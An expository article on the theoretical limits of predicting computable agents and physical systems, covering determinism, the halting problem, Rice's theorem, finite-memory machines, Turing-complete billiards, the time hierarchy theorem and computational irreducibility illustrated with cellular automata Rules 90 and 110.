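# Limits on predicting the behaviour of computable agents and social systems

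## What does it mean to say that behaviour cannot be predicted?

Predicting behaviour means stating, before an agent acts, what it will do or how likely each of its options is. An agent is anything that takes in information and chooses among actions, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. People constantly predict what others will do and are mostly right, as drivers are when two cars approach a junction. But several bodies of theory set limits on prediction. Computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies what step-by-step procedures can work out, contains proofs that no program can answer certain questions about what programs will do. Learning theory has related results about forecasters who learn from observation, and game theory has others about players who try to anticipate each other. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued, on other grounds, that social science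 has no laws from which to predict behaviour.

Writers often summarise such results by saying that human behaviour is unpredictable. Readers cannot judge that claim without knowing what the predictor had to predict and what means were available to it.

### The parts of a prediction task

A prediction task has six parts: the system, the property of its behaviour to be predicted, the time horizon (how far ahead the prediction must reach), the information available to the predictor, the computing time it may use, and the standard of success. That standard may be certainty, good accuracy on average, or merely doing better than guessing.

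Whether behaviour can be predicted depends on what is being predicted, what information is available and how accurate the prediction must be. Suppose a colleague, Dana, orders lentil soup in the office canteen on four days out of five and something else on the remaining days, in no pattern that anyone has found. Nobody can name with certainty the dish she will order on a Thursday three weeks from now, even with a record of her past orders and unlimited time to study it. But a predictor who only has to be right on at least three days in four can answer "lentil soup" every time. If the canteen takes orders in advance, the predictor can look at the form Dana has already handed in. If the question is only whether her dish will contain meat, and she has been a vegetarian for twenty years, the answer is almost certainly no. The kitchen has to forecast how many portions of soup its two hundred regular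 customers will order, and it does this well enough to buy lentils weeks ahead and seldom run out.

Computing time hardly matters when predicting Dana's lunch. It would matter if the predictor had only two seconds to search a million customers' orders for someone like her.

Predictability also depends on the question for objects far simpler than Dana. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, a ball rolls without friction on a billiard table with a rounded obstacle in the middle. Each time the ball strikes the obstacle, any small difference in its direction grows. If an observer divides the table into quarters and notes every thirty seconds which quarter holds the ball, the resulting list looks thoroughly random. If the observer instead uses squares two centimetres wide and looks every tenth of a second, the same motion produces a list that is far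 from random, since the last few squares are a good guide to the next.

### Determinism and predictability

Determinism is the view that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. It is a claim about the world, not about what anyone can predict. Determinism and predictability have been easy to confuse since the early nineteenth century, when the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace explained determinism by describing a predictor. He imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of every object at a given instant, and could analyse all these data. He wrote that "nothing would be uncertain" to this intelligence, which would see the future as plainly as the past.

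Laplace imagined prediction under the most favourable conditions. His intelligence has complete information and unlimited computing power, and it never has to tell anyone what it foresees. Human predictors have incomplete information and limited computing power, and they sometimes have to disclose their predictions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later mathematical work showed that no intelligence inside a world remotely like ours, not even an infinite one, could have enough computing power to predict that world's future. On this account, determinism and predictability are "simply not logically connected at all" for finite agents within the world.

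Determinism and predictability are separate properties. A deterministic system can be unpredictable to anyone who has only a rough measurement of its starting state, as the ball on the billiard table is after enough collisions. A system with real chance in it can still be highly predictable in some respects. For example, ten thousand tosses of a fair coin will almost certainly give close to five thousand heads. The physicist Karl Svozil points out in *Physical Unknowables* that unpredictability is trivial in a system without deterministic laws, because it follows from the description of the system. We can prove an interesting theorem that a system's behaviour is unpredictable only if the system follows definite rules, since a proof has to start from rules. The theorems of computability theory apply to systems that obey causal laws exactly, so they give no support to the idea that people are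 free of such laws.

### Four reasons why a prediction may fail

Sometimes a prediction cannot be correct because the system responds to it by doing something else. Suppose a box has a lamp and a slot. Anyone who wants to predict whether the lamp will be on at noon must put the prediction into the slot, and the wiring then switches the lamp to the opposite state. No prediction put into the slot can come true, however much the predictor knows about the wiring. Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, says it is not hard to show that such a device is physically possible, and asks what would happen if Laplace's intelligence had to reveal its forecast to one. An agent that learns what somebody predicted of it and does something else is a contrary agent. The predictor fails because the prediction is disclosed to the device, so an observer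 who sees what went into the slot and keeps quiet can predict the lamp correctly every day. A similar construction underlies the halting problem, the question of whether one program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

A second obstacle is the amount of computation required. The predictor may have all the relevant facts and a method that is sure to find the answer, and still finish after the event. The truth-table test, for example, checks whether a formula that joins simple statements with "and", "or" and "not" is true whichever of the statements are true. A formula with *n* simple statements needs a table of 2<sup>*n*</sup> rows: 1,024 rows for ten statements, and more than a billion billion for sixty. If a minister promised to resign if a certain formula with sixty statements passed the test, the promise and the rules of logic would immediately determine whether the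 minister was to resign. But a machine that checked a billion rows a second would need more than thirty-six years to confirm a pass by this method. A faster machine or a better method might help, though whether a better method exists is a separate question for each kind of problem.

The most familiar reason predictions fail is missing information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Mary, who looks up on a clear night, notices a bright blue star, and decides to stay outside a little longer. The star's light entered the solar system only about a day earlier, so a predictor who knew the state of the whole solar system one month before would not have known about the light that affected her decision. To be sure of including every influence on her that evening, the predictor would have needed to know the state of a sphere one light-month in radius. Nobody makes everyday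 predictions this way, but the example shows that even a full description of an agent can leave out things that will later affect what the agent does.

The last reason is that the process is random, or so sensitive to tiny differences that it might as well be. According to Svozil, most physicists hold that nothing determines the outcome of a single quantum event, although a minority still hopes for a theory that would supply a cause. A deterministic process can also be unpredictable if it is sensitive enough. Svozil illustrates this with a simple rule, given here in decimal digits. The state of a system is a number between 0 and 1, and each step deletes the first digit after the point and moves the rest one place to the left. An instrument that reads two digits cannot distinguish 0.4127 from 0.4193, but two steps later the readings are 0.27 and 0.93. The rule is deterministic and computable,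 but forecasting each further step requires measuring one more digit, and no instrument can measure unlimited digits. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell observed in 1873 that where a minute variation in the present state can produce a sizeable difference later, approximate knowledge of the present does not permit prediction.

Sensitivity belongs with randomness because both leave a predictor in much the same position, having to settle for probabilities or a short horizon, though one could also classify it as a special case of missing information. Sensitivity and randomness may even be impossible to tell apart. The philosopher Patrick Suppes argued from theorems about billiard-like systems that some processes fit a deterministic and a chance-based description equally well, however many observations one makes. John Winnie has disputed this conclusion, partly by arguing that finer observation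 can reveal order that a coarse record hides.

In practice, behaviour may be hard to predict for several reasons at once. When Dana doesn't order her usual lentil soup, her choice may depend on something she knows that the record omits, or on the length of the queue when she arrives. Finding out which matters because the remedies differ. More records would help with the first but do little for the second. If she has heard that her colleagues bet on her lunch and she likes to prove them wrong, the remedy is to stop telling her about the bets.

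### Turing machines, Church's theorem and computable agents

Much of the theory of prediction concerns agents that are programs or behave as if they were. A program is a finite list of exact instructions. Logicians call a procedure mechanical, or effective, if it consists of such instructions, reaches its result in a finite number of steps, and can be carried out by a person using only pencil and paper, without any insight. Long multiplication and the truth-table test are both effective procedures, although applying the truth-table test by hand to a long formula is impractical.

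In 1936 the English mathematician Alan Turing replaced this informal idea with an exact one. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer whose memory is an endless paper tape, divided into squares that each hold at most one symbol. A scanner looks at one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a fixed table of rules says whether to print or erase a symbol, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. For instance, a machine that adds one to a number written as a row of strokes needs one rule to move right when it reads a stroke and another to print a stroke and stop when it reads a blank square. Turing also showed how to build a universal machine, which reads a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and imitates it, and ordinary computers work on the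 same plan.

The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a mechanical procedure can calculate. The American logician Alonzo Church independently made an equivalent proposal. The evidence for the thesis is strong. Definitions that looked quite different, including Church's and Turing's, turned out to pick out exactly the same calculations, and Turing carefully analysed what a human clerk does when calculating by rule. Whether the thesis can be proved is disputed, because "mechanical procedure" is an everyday notion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), the logician Saul Kripke thought it could be. Turing thought that arguments for it must ultimately appeal to intuition, and described the status of a closely related claim as "something between a theorem and a definition".

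Church's theorem is a different thing altogether. It answers a question that the German mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had called the main problem of their field in 1928. First-order logic is the standard formal language for statements with "every" and "some", and a formula is provable if one can derive it from the axioms by the rules. Hilbert and Ackermann wanted a mechanical procedure that would take any formula and report whether it was provable. Church's theorem is the proof that no such procedure exists. Church and Turing each found it in 1936, Church a few months earlier. The same holds for consistent theories that contain basic arithmetic. (An inconsistent theory is no challenge, since everything is provable in it and the answer is always yes.)

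This negative result rules out a single procedure for all formulas, but not procedures for particular classes of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem* recounts that logicians already had procedures for large classes of formulas, including all those that ascribe properties to single things without relating one thing to another. Computer scientists today use many such partial procedures.

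The Church–Turing thesis is a different claim from the theorem that Church and Turing proved, though people who write about prediction sometimes confuse the two. According to the thesis, Turing machines can carry out every mechanical procedure, which nobody has proved to general satisfaction. The theorem is that no Turing machine, and nothing equivalent to one, can decide which formulas are provable. The thesis extends this result to every mechanical procedure, but someone who doubts the thesis must still accept the result for Turing machines and their equivalents.

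An agent is computable if a Turing machine, given the same inputs, could produce the same choices. A chess program is a computable agent unless it draws on a source of true randomness. It does not follow from the Church-Turing thesis that people are computable agents, because the thesis concerns what people can calculate by following rules and leaves open what else goes on in their heads. The philosopher Jack Copeland named this mistaken inference the Church-Turing fallacy. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, examined the main attempts to repair the inference and found that none succeeds. One attempt starts from the claim that all physical systems, including brains, behave in ways that a Turing machine can compute. Any truly random process refutes that claim as it stands. A weaker claim is that a Turing machine can simulate every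 finite physical system to any specified accuracy, which is an open question according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Treating people as computable agents is an empirical assumption, though not a far-fetched one. Designs for machines more powerful than Turing machines rely on exotic physics, and Piccinini sees little reason to think that brains have access to it. Over a limited period of a person's life, the assumption is weak. If the person could meet only finitely many distinguishable situations, and would make a definite choice in each, then a finite table of those choices exists in principle, and a Turing machine could look up the answers, even if nobody could write the table down. The assumption is more substantive when a result concerns behaviour that continues forever, or a program that somebody has to find.

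Arguments about the limits of prediction differ in how much they depend on the assumption that agents are computable. Those that start from the halting problem assume that the predictor is a program, which by the Church-Turing thesis covers every predictor who works by rule. As Svozil explains, they require the predicted system only to be deterministic and able to carry out any program. A person can meet that condition by following instructions, given enough paper and time; Turing wrote in 1948 that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is "in effect a universal machine". Proofs about learning to forecast any computable agent by watching it need the full assumption, as do results in game theory that take the players' strategies to be programs. The example of the lamp in the box requires no assumption about computation, only that the agent hears the forecast and can do something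 else.

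## Can one program foretell what every other program will do?

No program can correctly predict, in every case, whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. This prediction task, called the halting problem, is impossible even though programs ought to be the easiest agents to predict. The predictor has the full text of the program and its input, so it knows every rule that the program follows, and nothing in the program is random. The predictor may also take as long as it likes, provided that it eventually answers.

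In *On Computable Numbers, With an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) proved a closely related result, that there is "no general process" for finding out whether a machine will go on printing digits forever. The version about whether a program stops came later and has a shorter proof.

### The proof

A program is a text, so one program can take another as its input. A University of Illinois computing course gives virus scanners as an example. A program can even take its own text as input, as when a word-counting program counts its own words. Svozil's *Undecidability everywhere?* gives the following proof.

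1. Suppose that someone has written a program, PREDICT, that solves the halting problem. Given the text of any program and any input, PREDICT always finishes and gives the correct answer, "stops" or "runs forever".
2. Use PREDICT as a component of a new program, CONTRARY, whose input is the text of a program. CONTRARY copies this text and uses PREDICT to find out what the program would do if its input were its own text.
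3. If the answer is "stops", CONTRARY goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs forever", CONTRARY stops at once.
4. Now run CONTRARY on its own text. PREDICT has to say what CONTRARY does when its input is its own text, which is exactly the run in progress. If PREDICT answers "stops", CONTRARY runs forever. If PREDICT answers "runs forever", CONTRARY stops. PREDICT is wrong either way, although we supposed that it is always right.

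Any programmer can write the parts of CONTRARY that copy a text, loop or stop. The only part that can be impossible is PREDICT.

This is a diagonal argument, a proof that builds, from any proposed predictor, a case on which that predictor fails. For any real program offered as a halting predictor, a programmer can write a real program on which it either answers wrongly or never answers. Other predictors may handle that program correctly. The programmer could even add the correct answer to the original predictor as an exception, but that would make it a different predictor, which would fail on a different CONTRARY.

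CONTRARY is like the box with the lamp, except that keeping the prediction secret doesn't help, because CONTRARY computes it with its own copy of the predictor.

The easy half of the task is confirming that a program stops, which an observer can do by running it and waiting. This method can't confirm that a program never stops, because however long the observer has waited, the program might still stop later.

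### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953) showed in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* that the limit on predicting whether a program stops also applies to a very wide range of other questions about its behaviour.

Rice's theorem is that, for any non-trivial property of what programs compute, no program can decide for every program whether that program has the property. What a program computes is the output, if any, that it gives for each input, so two programs can compute the same thing even if their texts and running times differ. A property belongs to what is computed if any two programs that compute the same thing either both have it or both lack it. It is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. Rice wrote about the sets of numbers that programs list, and the Open Logic Project's *Rice’s Theorem* gives the version for inputs and outputs.

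Suppose an office canteen lets staff send programs that read the day's menu and print the name of a dish to order. No general method can determine, for every such program, whether any possible menu would lead it to order beef, because that is a non-trivial property of what the program computes. The theorem doesn't apply to the length of a program's text or to its running time. Anyone can check whether the text is longer than a thousand lines by counting them, and can find out whether the program prints its order from today's menu within a million steps by running it for that many steps. The Illinois course's statement that programs cannot answer "any non-trivial question about other programs" therefore overstates the theorem.

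The proof works by reduction, which means showing that a solution to one problem would also solve another that is known to be unsolvable. Suppose that a program called CHECK could decide whether any given program ever orders beef. To find out whether a program M stops on an input *w*, we write a new ordering program, N. Whatever the menu, N first runs M on *w*, ignoring any output, and prints "beef" if that run ends. So if M stops on *w*, N orders beef from every menu, and if M runs forever, N never orders anything. We can therefore find out whether M stops on *w* by giving CHECK the text of N, without running N. Since this would work for every M and *w*, CHECK would solve the halting problem, so CHECK cannot exist.

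The same proof works for other properties if the second stage of N imitates a program that has the property. The proof assumes that a program that never gives any output lacks the property. If such a program has the property, we can apply the proof to the opposite property instead, because a method for deciding one would also decide the other.

### A single program and a deadline

Rice added that "there will exist special methods for particular functions". Undecidability is a feature of a class of questions. As course notes from Harvey Mudd College explain, words such as "decidable" apply to families of tasks that one algorithm handles in a uniform way. If the question is whether one program stops on one fixed input, a very short program that answers correctly always exists. One candidate prints "stops" and another prints "runs forever", and one of the two is right. This doesn't tell us which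 to trust, but it shows that the theorem cannot make any individual case unanswerable.

Individual cases can still be very hard. In *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, Moore (1990) mentions a machine that searches for counterexamples to Fermat's last theorem and stops only if it finds one. Predicting whether it would stop meant proving or disproving the theorem, which mathematicians had failed to do for more than three centuries. Andrew Wiles proved it a few years after Moore wrote, so we now know the machine would run forever. His proof took years of work on that one problem, and it doesn't help predict machines that search for something else.

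The restriction to one fixed input is necessary. A universal machine is a single program, but its input can describe any other program, so no method correctly predicts what it will do for every input.

A predictor can also be useful without covering every case. According to the Illinois course, existing programs can determine whether most of the programs we give them will halt, and must return "unknown" for the rest. Some restricted classes of programs allow a complete method. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) cites Turing machines with two states and two symbols, whose halting problem is decidable.

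The theorem also depends on there being no deadline. Whether a program will stop within a billion steps is always decidable, by running it for a billion steps. Only the question whether it will *ever* stop escapes every general method. Most questions that people ask about agents have a deadline, such as what a customer will order by noon or whether a firm will default this year. (Whether a predictor can get the answer sooner than by running the program is a separate problem.)

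### Machines with finite memory

The halting problem is undecidable for Turing machines, which have an endless tape, but it is decidable in principle for computers with a fixed amount of memory, which includes every computer ever built.

A machine with *n* bits of memory, counting everything about it that can change, has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible states. If the machine is deterministic and receives nothing from outside once it has started, its current state determines everything it does next. If we record its state at the start and after each of the next 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, we have one more record than there are states, so at least two records must be the same. Once the machine returns to an earlier state, it repeats the same cycle forever. A machine that hasn't stopped after 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps will therefore never stop. Running it for that long also shows whether it will ever reach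 any other given state.

A program can use the same reasoning to decide whether a Turing machine ever uses more than 500 squares of its tape on a given input, which lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College list as a structural question about machines. The machine has only finitely many possible configurations within 500 squares, so it must eventually leave those squares, stop or repeat a configuration.

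A decidable question can still be impractical to answer. For *n* = 300, which is enough memory for about thirty-seven letters of text, 2<sup>*n*</sup> is about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. At a billion steps a second, that many steps would take more than 10<sup>73</sup> years. For a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, the number of states has more than thirty-eight billion digits. These are upper limits, and many machines repeat themselves far sooner. A machine that only switches a light on and off, for example, repeats after two steps. The method also needs more memory than the machine it is predicting, since it must imitate the machine's *n* bits and count the steps as well, so no machine can apply it to itself.

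An observer of a closed machine with finite memory knows how long to wait before giving up, even if the wait is extremely long, but there is no general way to work this out for a Turing machine, which has unlimited memory. Let T(*n*) be the time taken by the slowest *n*-bit program that eventually stops. T(*n*) is finite because there are only finitely many programs of that length. Anyone who could calculate T(*n*) for every *n* could solve the halting problem by running any *n*-bit program for slightly longer than T(*n*) and checking whether it has stopped. Since no program can solve the halting problem, no program can calculate T(*n*) for every *n*. Svozil adds that T(*n*) eventually outgrows every function that a program can compute.

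The calculation assumed a closed machine, one that receives no signals from outside. If a machine does receive signals, a predictor can still work out whether some sequence of them would lead it to a given state, because there are only finitely many states to search. The machine's actual behaviour depends on which signals it gets. A predictor who doesn't know them lacks information, which is a different obstacle from undecidability.

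### Deciding almost every case

The proof of the halting theorem produces, for each predictor, one program that the predictor fails on. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2006), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, proved that such programs are vanishingly rare in one common model of Turing machines. A fast program can decide almost every case, in the sense that the proportion of *n*-state machines it decides approaches 100 per cent as *n* grows.

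In this model the tape has a left end and extends infinitely to the right. The machine starts at the left end with a tape full of zeros. If it tries to move left from the first square, its head falls off the tape and the computation breaks off, which Hamkins and Miasnikov count as not halting. Their method runs the machine until it halts, falls off, or enters one of its internal states for a second time. One of these must happen within *n* steps. The method determines whether the machine halts in the first two cases, but not in the third.

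It works because nearly every machine's head falls off the left end of the tape. If a machine's table of rules is filled in at random, the first rule sends the head left half the time, so half of all machines fall off at the first step. If there are many states, a machine that survives will nearly always go next to a state it has not used before, and the rule for that state is again equally likely to send the head left or right. For as long as this lasts, the head follows a random walk, and George Pólya proved in 1921 that such a walk is certain to go past the end eventually. By choosing a large enough number of states, *n*, Hamkins and Miasnikov could make the proportion of machines that fall off before repeating a state as close to 1 as they liked.

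The argument depends on the tape having an edge. In another standard model, the tape is endless in both directions, so the head cannot fall off. Hamkins and Miasnikov left open whether their conclusion holds for that model, and called the dependence on the model unsatisfactory. They also found a weaker result that holds for both models. A machine with *n* states and two symbols has 2*n* rules, and each rule names one of *n* + 1 next states, counting the halt state. The proportion of machines in which no rule leads to the halt state is (*n*/(*n* + 1))<sup>2*n*</sup>, which approaches 1/*e*<sup>2</sup>, or about 13.5 per cent, as *n* grows. The rules of such a machine are enough to show that it will never halt.

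The theorem is correct, but it reveals little about how often a predictor would fail in practice. Nobody writes programs by filling in tables at random, and the machines in the huge majority do nothing of interest before they fall off the tape. Hamkins and Miasnikov make a similar point about C++. The vast majority of texts contain errors that prevent them from running, so if we counted every text as a program, almost every program would be trivial to predict.

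### A billiard ball that computes

Predicting a physical system is undecidable in general if the system can imitate any Turing machine. A method that predicted the system in every case would also predict every Turing machine, and no such method exists. Moore showed in 1990 that even a single moving particle can imitate any Turing machine.

Moore encoded a machine's tape and internal state as one endless sequence of digits. The two halves of the sequence give the coordinates of a point on a flat surface, and a particle passes upwards through the surface at that point. Mirrors above the surface then reflect the particle round so that it comes back through from below at a new point. Pairs of parabolic mirrors stretch or squeeze the particle's range of possible positions. This shifts every digit one place, which corresponds to moving the machine's head by one square. The digits nearest the middle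 determine which mirrors the particle meets, and these mirrors change the digits as the machine's table of rules requires. Each return through the surface is one step of the computation. The machine halts if the particle ever lands in a particular region.

So no general method can tell whether a particle will ever reach that region, even if its starting point is known exactly. This limit is different from sensitivity to small errors. Under the rule that deletes the first digit of a number at each step, a predictor who had all the digits could read off the answer. Moore also noted that paths which start close together typically separate more slowly in his system than in ordinary chaotic ones.

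Later researchers have found the same limit in other systems, as Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) recounts. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved that no general method can tell, from a description of how a material's particles interact, whether the material has a spectral gap, meaning that exciting it from its lowest energy state takes some minimum amount of energy. This doesn't prevent physicists from calculating the gap of a particular material such as copper. In 2021 Eva Miranda and three colleagues described an idealised fluid in which no general method can tell whether a floating object will ever drift into a certain region.

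Moore's particle moves in three dimensions, and he had suggested that simpler systems might be unable to compute in this way. Miranda and Ramos (2025), in *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete*, proved that a flat table with fixed walls and one particle is enough. They constructed a table for which no program can decide, for every computable starting point and direction, whether the particle's path will repeat. They also require the path to reproduce every step of the computation. This rules out a table whose builder first found out whether each computation halts and then arranged the walls to send the particle to one side or the other. The outcome on such a table would be just as undecidable, but the particle would not have computed anything.

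Their table is finite, but some of its walls have infinitely many, ever finer ripples. The particle's position on a line has to represent both the tape and the head's place on it, and the strip of the line set aside for each place shrinks by a factor of three with each square the head moves from the start. If the line is a metre long, the strip for a head twenty squares away is about 10<sup>−10</sup> metres wide, roughly the width of an atom. The whole contents of the tape must fit inside that strip, so the walls would have to steer the particle more precisely than any wall made of atoms could.

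Researchers disagree about how much these results matter outside mathematics. David Wolpert, who studies the limits of knowledge, told Quanta Magazine that they are profound but "ultimately have no implications for humans". Moore objected that the finiteness of life is no reason to dismiss infinite problems, and other physicists point out that scientists often use infinite models, as when forecasters treat the ocean as a continuous fluid. But an infinite model that predicts the ocean well over the next week may be useless for predicting what happens over unlimited time, and the undecidable questions are all about unlimited time. The calculation for finite memory applies to a real table with a limited number of distinguishable states.

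### Does autonomy make an agent undecidable?

Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, argues that undecidability separates autonomous agents from other systems. Azadi calls an agent autonomous if it has internal states that do not depend only on what it is currently sensing, chooses its actions partly on the basis of those states, and can both read from and write to its surroundings. The central theorem is that for every such agent there is some condition for which no single program can tell, for every starting point, whether the agent and its surroundings will ever reach it. To prove this, Azadi has the agent act as the control unit of a universal Turing machine and use its surroundings as the tape. A method for predicting whether the agent ever reaches its final state would then solve the halting problem.

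A small robot that gathers balls in a closed corridor is a counterexample to the theorem as worded. The corridor has eight squares, each of which may or may not hold a ball. The robot has four bits of memory, including one that records whether it is carrying a ball, and it follows fixed rules for gathering the balls at one end. It remembers, it acts partly on what it remembers, and it reads and changes its surroundings, so it meets all three conditions. The balls take eight bits to describe, the robot's position three and its memory four, which makes fifteen bits and 32,768 possible states. An ordinary computer could follow the robot through all of them almost instantly. Whether the robot will ever reach a given state is therefore decidable from every starting point.

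Azadi accepts in the first lemma that such questions are decidable for machines with a finite number of states. But Azadi then gives the agent whatever rules a universal machine needs and surroundings that can serve as an unlimited tape. This shows only that *some* agent that meets the definition could imitate a universal machine, not that every such agent does.

The formal statement of the theorem also assumes that the agent can achieve arbitrary goals. The robot cannot, so this assumption rules out the counterexample. But it also excludes every other agent with finite memory in finite surroundings. Taken literally, it excludes all computable agents, because one possible goal is to solve the halting problem. Azadi lists the assumption of unbounded resources as one of the framework's limitations and leaves the effect of finite resources on autonomy to future work.

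If the surroundings do provide unlimited storage, a finite agent can be undecidable, but so can Moore's particle, which has no goals and regulates nothing. Undecidability therefore doesn't distinguish autonomous systems from others. It also doesn't make all of an agent's behaviour unpredictable. If Dana spent her afternoons following the rules of a universal Turing machine on an endless supply of paper, no general method could tell, for every problem she might start, whether she would ever finish, but her colleagues could still predict what she would eat.

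## Is there a faster way to find out what an agent will do than to run it?

Anyone who has an agent's program and its inputs can run the program up to a deadline to find out what the agent will do by then. But a forecast that arrives after the decision is of little use, so the predictor needs a method faster than the agent itself. No method is faster for every agent, but faster methods exist for many particular agents and questions.

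### The time hierarchy theorem

In *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2013) applies a theorem about computing time to "deciders", which are programs that answer yes or no to a question. A decider must answer within T steps, where T may grow with the length of the program and the question, and failing to answer in time counts as a no. Lloyd's example is a dog that must fight if it has not decided to flee by a certain point. Lloyd argues that any general method for predicting what a decider will decide within time T must sometimes take longer than T.

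The proof adapts the diagonal argument for the halting problem. Suppose a program called FORECAST could report, within T steps, how any decider will answer any question. A programmer could then use it to build a decider called OPPOSITE, just as CONTRARY was built from PREDICT. OPPOSITE, when run on its own text, gives whichever answer FORECAST did not report.

Unlike a correct halting predictor, a correct FORECAST exists, because it can run the decider for T steps. Only a fast one is impossible. If FORECAST takes longer than T steps, OPPOSITE misses its deadline, which counts as no, so FORECAST can correctly report no.

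Lloyd's sketch leaves out the time that OPPOSITE spends copying its text and reversing the answer. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns accounted for such details in 1965, when they proved what is now called the time hierarchy theorem. Under this theorem, machines given sufficiently more time can solve some yes-or-no problems that no machine can solve within the original time limit. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) gives the example of problems of size *n* that machines can solve in about *n*<sup>2</sup>(log *n*)<sup>2</sup> steps but not in any fixed multiple of *n*<sup>2</sup> steps.

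The predictor need not be much slower than the decider either. According to Lloyd, T<sup>2</sup> steps are enough for the reversed answers, but Zwirn and Delahaye cite universal machines that can simulate any other machine with a slowdown proportional to the logarithm of its running time. For a run of a million steps, the base-2 logarithm is about twenty.

### What a slow general method leaves open

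The theorem concerns the number of steps, not how long each step takes. Suppose a decider performs a million steps in one second, and a predictor needs twenty steps to imitate each of them. If the predictor's computer performs a billion steps a second, it will have the answer in a fiftieth of a second. Lloyd imagines a computer that simulates a brain faster than the brain works and reaches the brain's decision first.

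The theorem is also limited to methods that must work for every decider. Lloyd's simplest decider is a thermostat with two internal states, "too cold" and "OK", and anyone can predict its behaviour from the temperature and the setting. The theorem does not rule out a fast answer about a single decision, just as the halting theorem does not rule out determining whether a particular program halts.

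Lloyd writes that anyone who wants to predict our decisions must make at least as much computational effort, on average, as we do. His proof shows only that every general method of prediction is slow on some decider. It doesn't establish an average over the decisions that people actually make. Lloyd's own lunch orders are a counterexample to the stronger claim. For years he and his wife went to the same restaurant in Santa Fe, and he always studied the menu at length and then ordered the half plate of chile rellenos. He felt that anything was possible until he chose, but his wife knew all along what he would order.

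A predictor who needs to be right only nine times in ten may have a much easier task than the one in the theorem. For deciders without a deadline, Lloyd cites a proof that every prediction method fails in some fraction of cases, but that better methods can make this fraction smaller.

Lloyd is mainly interested in people who try to predict themselves. He argues that simulating one's own decision process takes longer than deciding, and that this explains why people feel free even if their decisions are determined. The argument has the same gap when taken as a general limit on self-prediction, since people often know what they will order before they read the menu.

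### Computational irreducibility

The time hierarchy theorem is about all programs at once, whereas the physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility applies to individual systems. A system is computationally irreducible if the only way to find its state after *n* steps is to work through all *n* steps. The orbit of a planet is reducible, because astronomers can calculate where the planet will be in a century without following it day by day. Wolfram conjectured that most systems with complicated behaviour are irreducible. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he suggested that human brains are among them, and that this is why the will appears to be free.

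Wolfram didn't define irreducibility exactly. It would be too strict to require that every program that predicts a system pass through the system's own states. A program could work out the mirror image of each state and flip only the last one. The system would then not count as irreducible, even though the program is not a shortcut. Zwirn and Delahaye therefore allow for programs that follow nearly the same path. Their definition applies to functions that assign a number *f*(*n*) to each whole number *n*, such as a code for the *n*th state of a system. Such a function is irreducible if every machine that computes *f*(*n*) for all *n* must produce along the way, in order, data from which a single fixed program can quickly recover *f*(1), *f*(2) and so on. "Quickly" means in a time that becomes negligible, as *n* grows, compared with the average time per value of the most efficient machine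 that lists all the values.

From this definition they proved that if a function is irreducible, no machine can compute it more than a constant factor faster than by listing its values one after another. They offered a list of candidates but did not prove that any particular function is irreducible.

The decimal digits of 2<sup>*n*</sup>, one candidate for an irreducible function, can be computed with a shortcut that is easy to overlook. Starting from 2, reaching 2<sup>1024</sup> takes 1,023 doublings but only ten squarings (2, 4, 16, 256 and so on), which skip nearly all the values in between. With fast methods for multiplying long numbers, squaring is faster than doubling by a margin that grows with *n*, so by Zwirn and Delahaye's own theorem this function is not irreducible. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for two of the other candidates, the systems called Rule 30 and Rule 110.

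### Rule 90 and Rule 110

Rules 90 and 110 are cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that update together in discrete steps, according to a fixed rule that depends on each cell and its neighbours. In the elementary automata that Wolfram studied, each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends on itself and the cell on either side. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each pattern, so there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 possible rules. A rule's number is its eight outcomes read in binary.

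| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next value under Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Next value under Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. If the automaton starts from a single 1, the first rows are 1, 101, 10001, 1010101 and 100000001, each centred under the one before. Every second cell in these rows is 0. Removing those cells leaves 1, 11, 101, 1111 and 10001, which is Pascal's triangle (1; 1, 1; 1, 2, 1; 1, 3, 3, 1; 1, 4, 6, 4, 1) with each odd number replaced by 1 and each even number by 0. The patterns match because each number in Pascal's triangle is the sum of the two above it, and a sum of two numbers is odd if exactly one of them is odd and even otherwise.

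The entries of Pascal's triangle are the binomial coefficients, and a theorem that Édouard Lucas published in 1878 provides a shortcut for finding which are odd. It implies that, if we count rows and places from 0, the entry at place *k* of row *n* is odd exactly when *n* has a 1 in every binary position where *k* does. To find the value of a cell in row 1,000,000, a predictor compares two binary numbers of at most twenty digits. Running the automaton to that row would take about a trillion updates.

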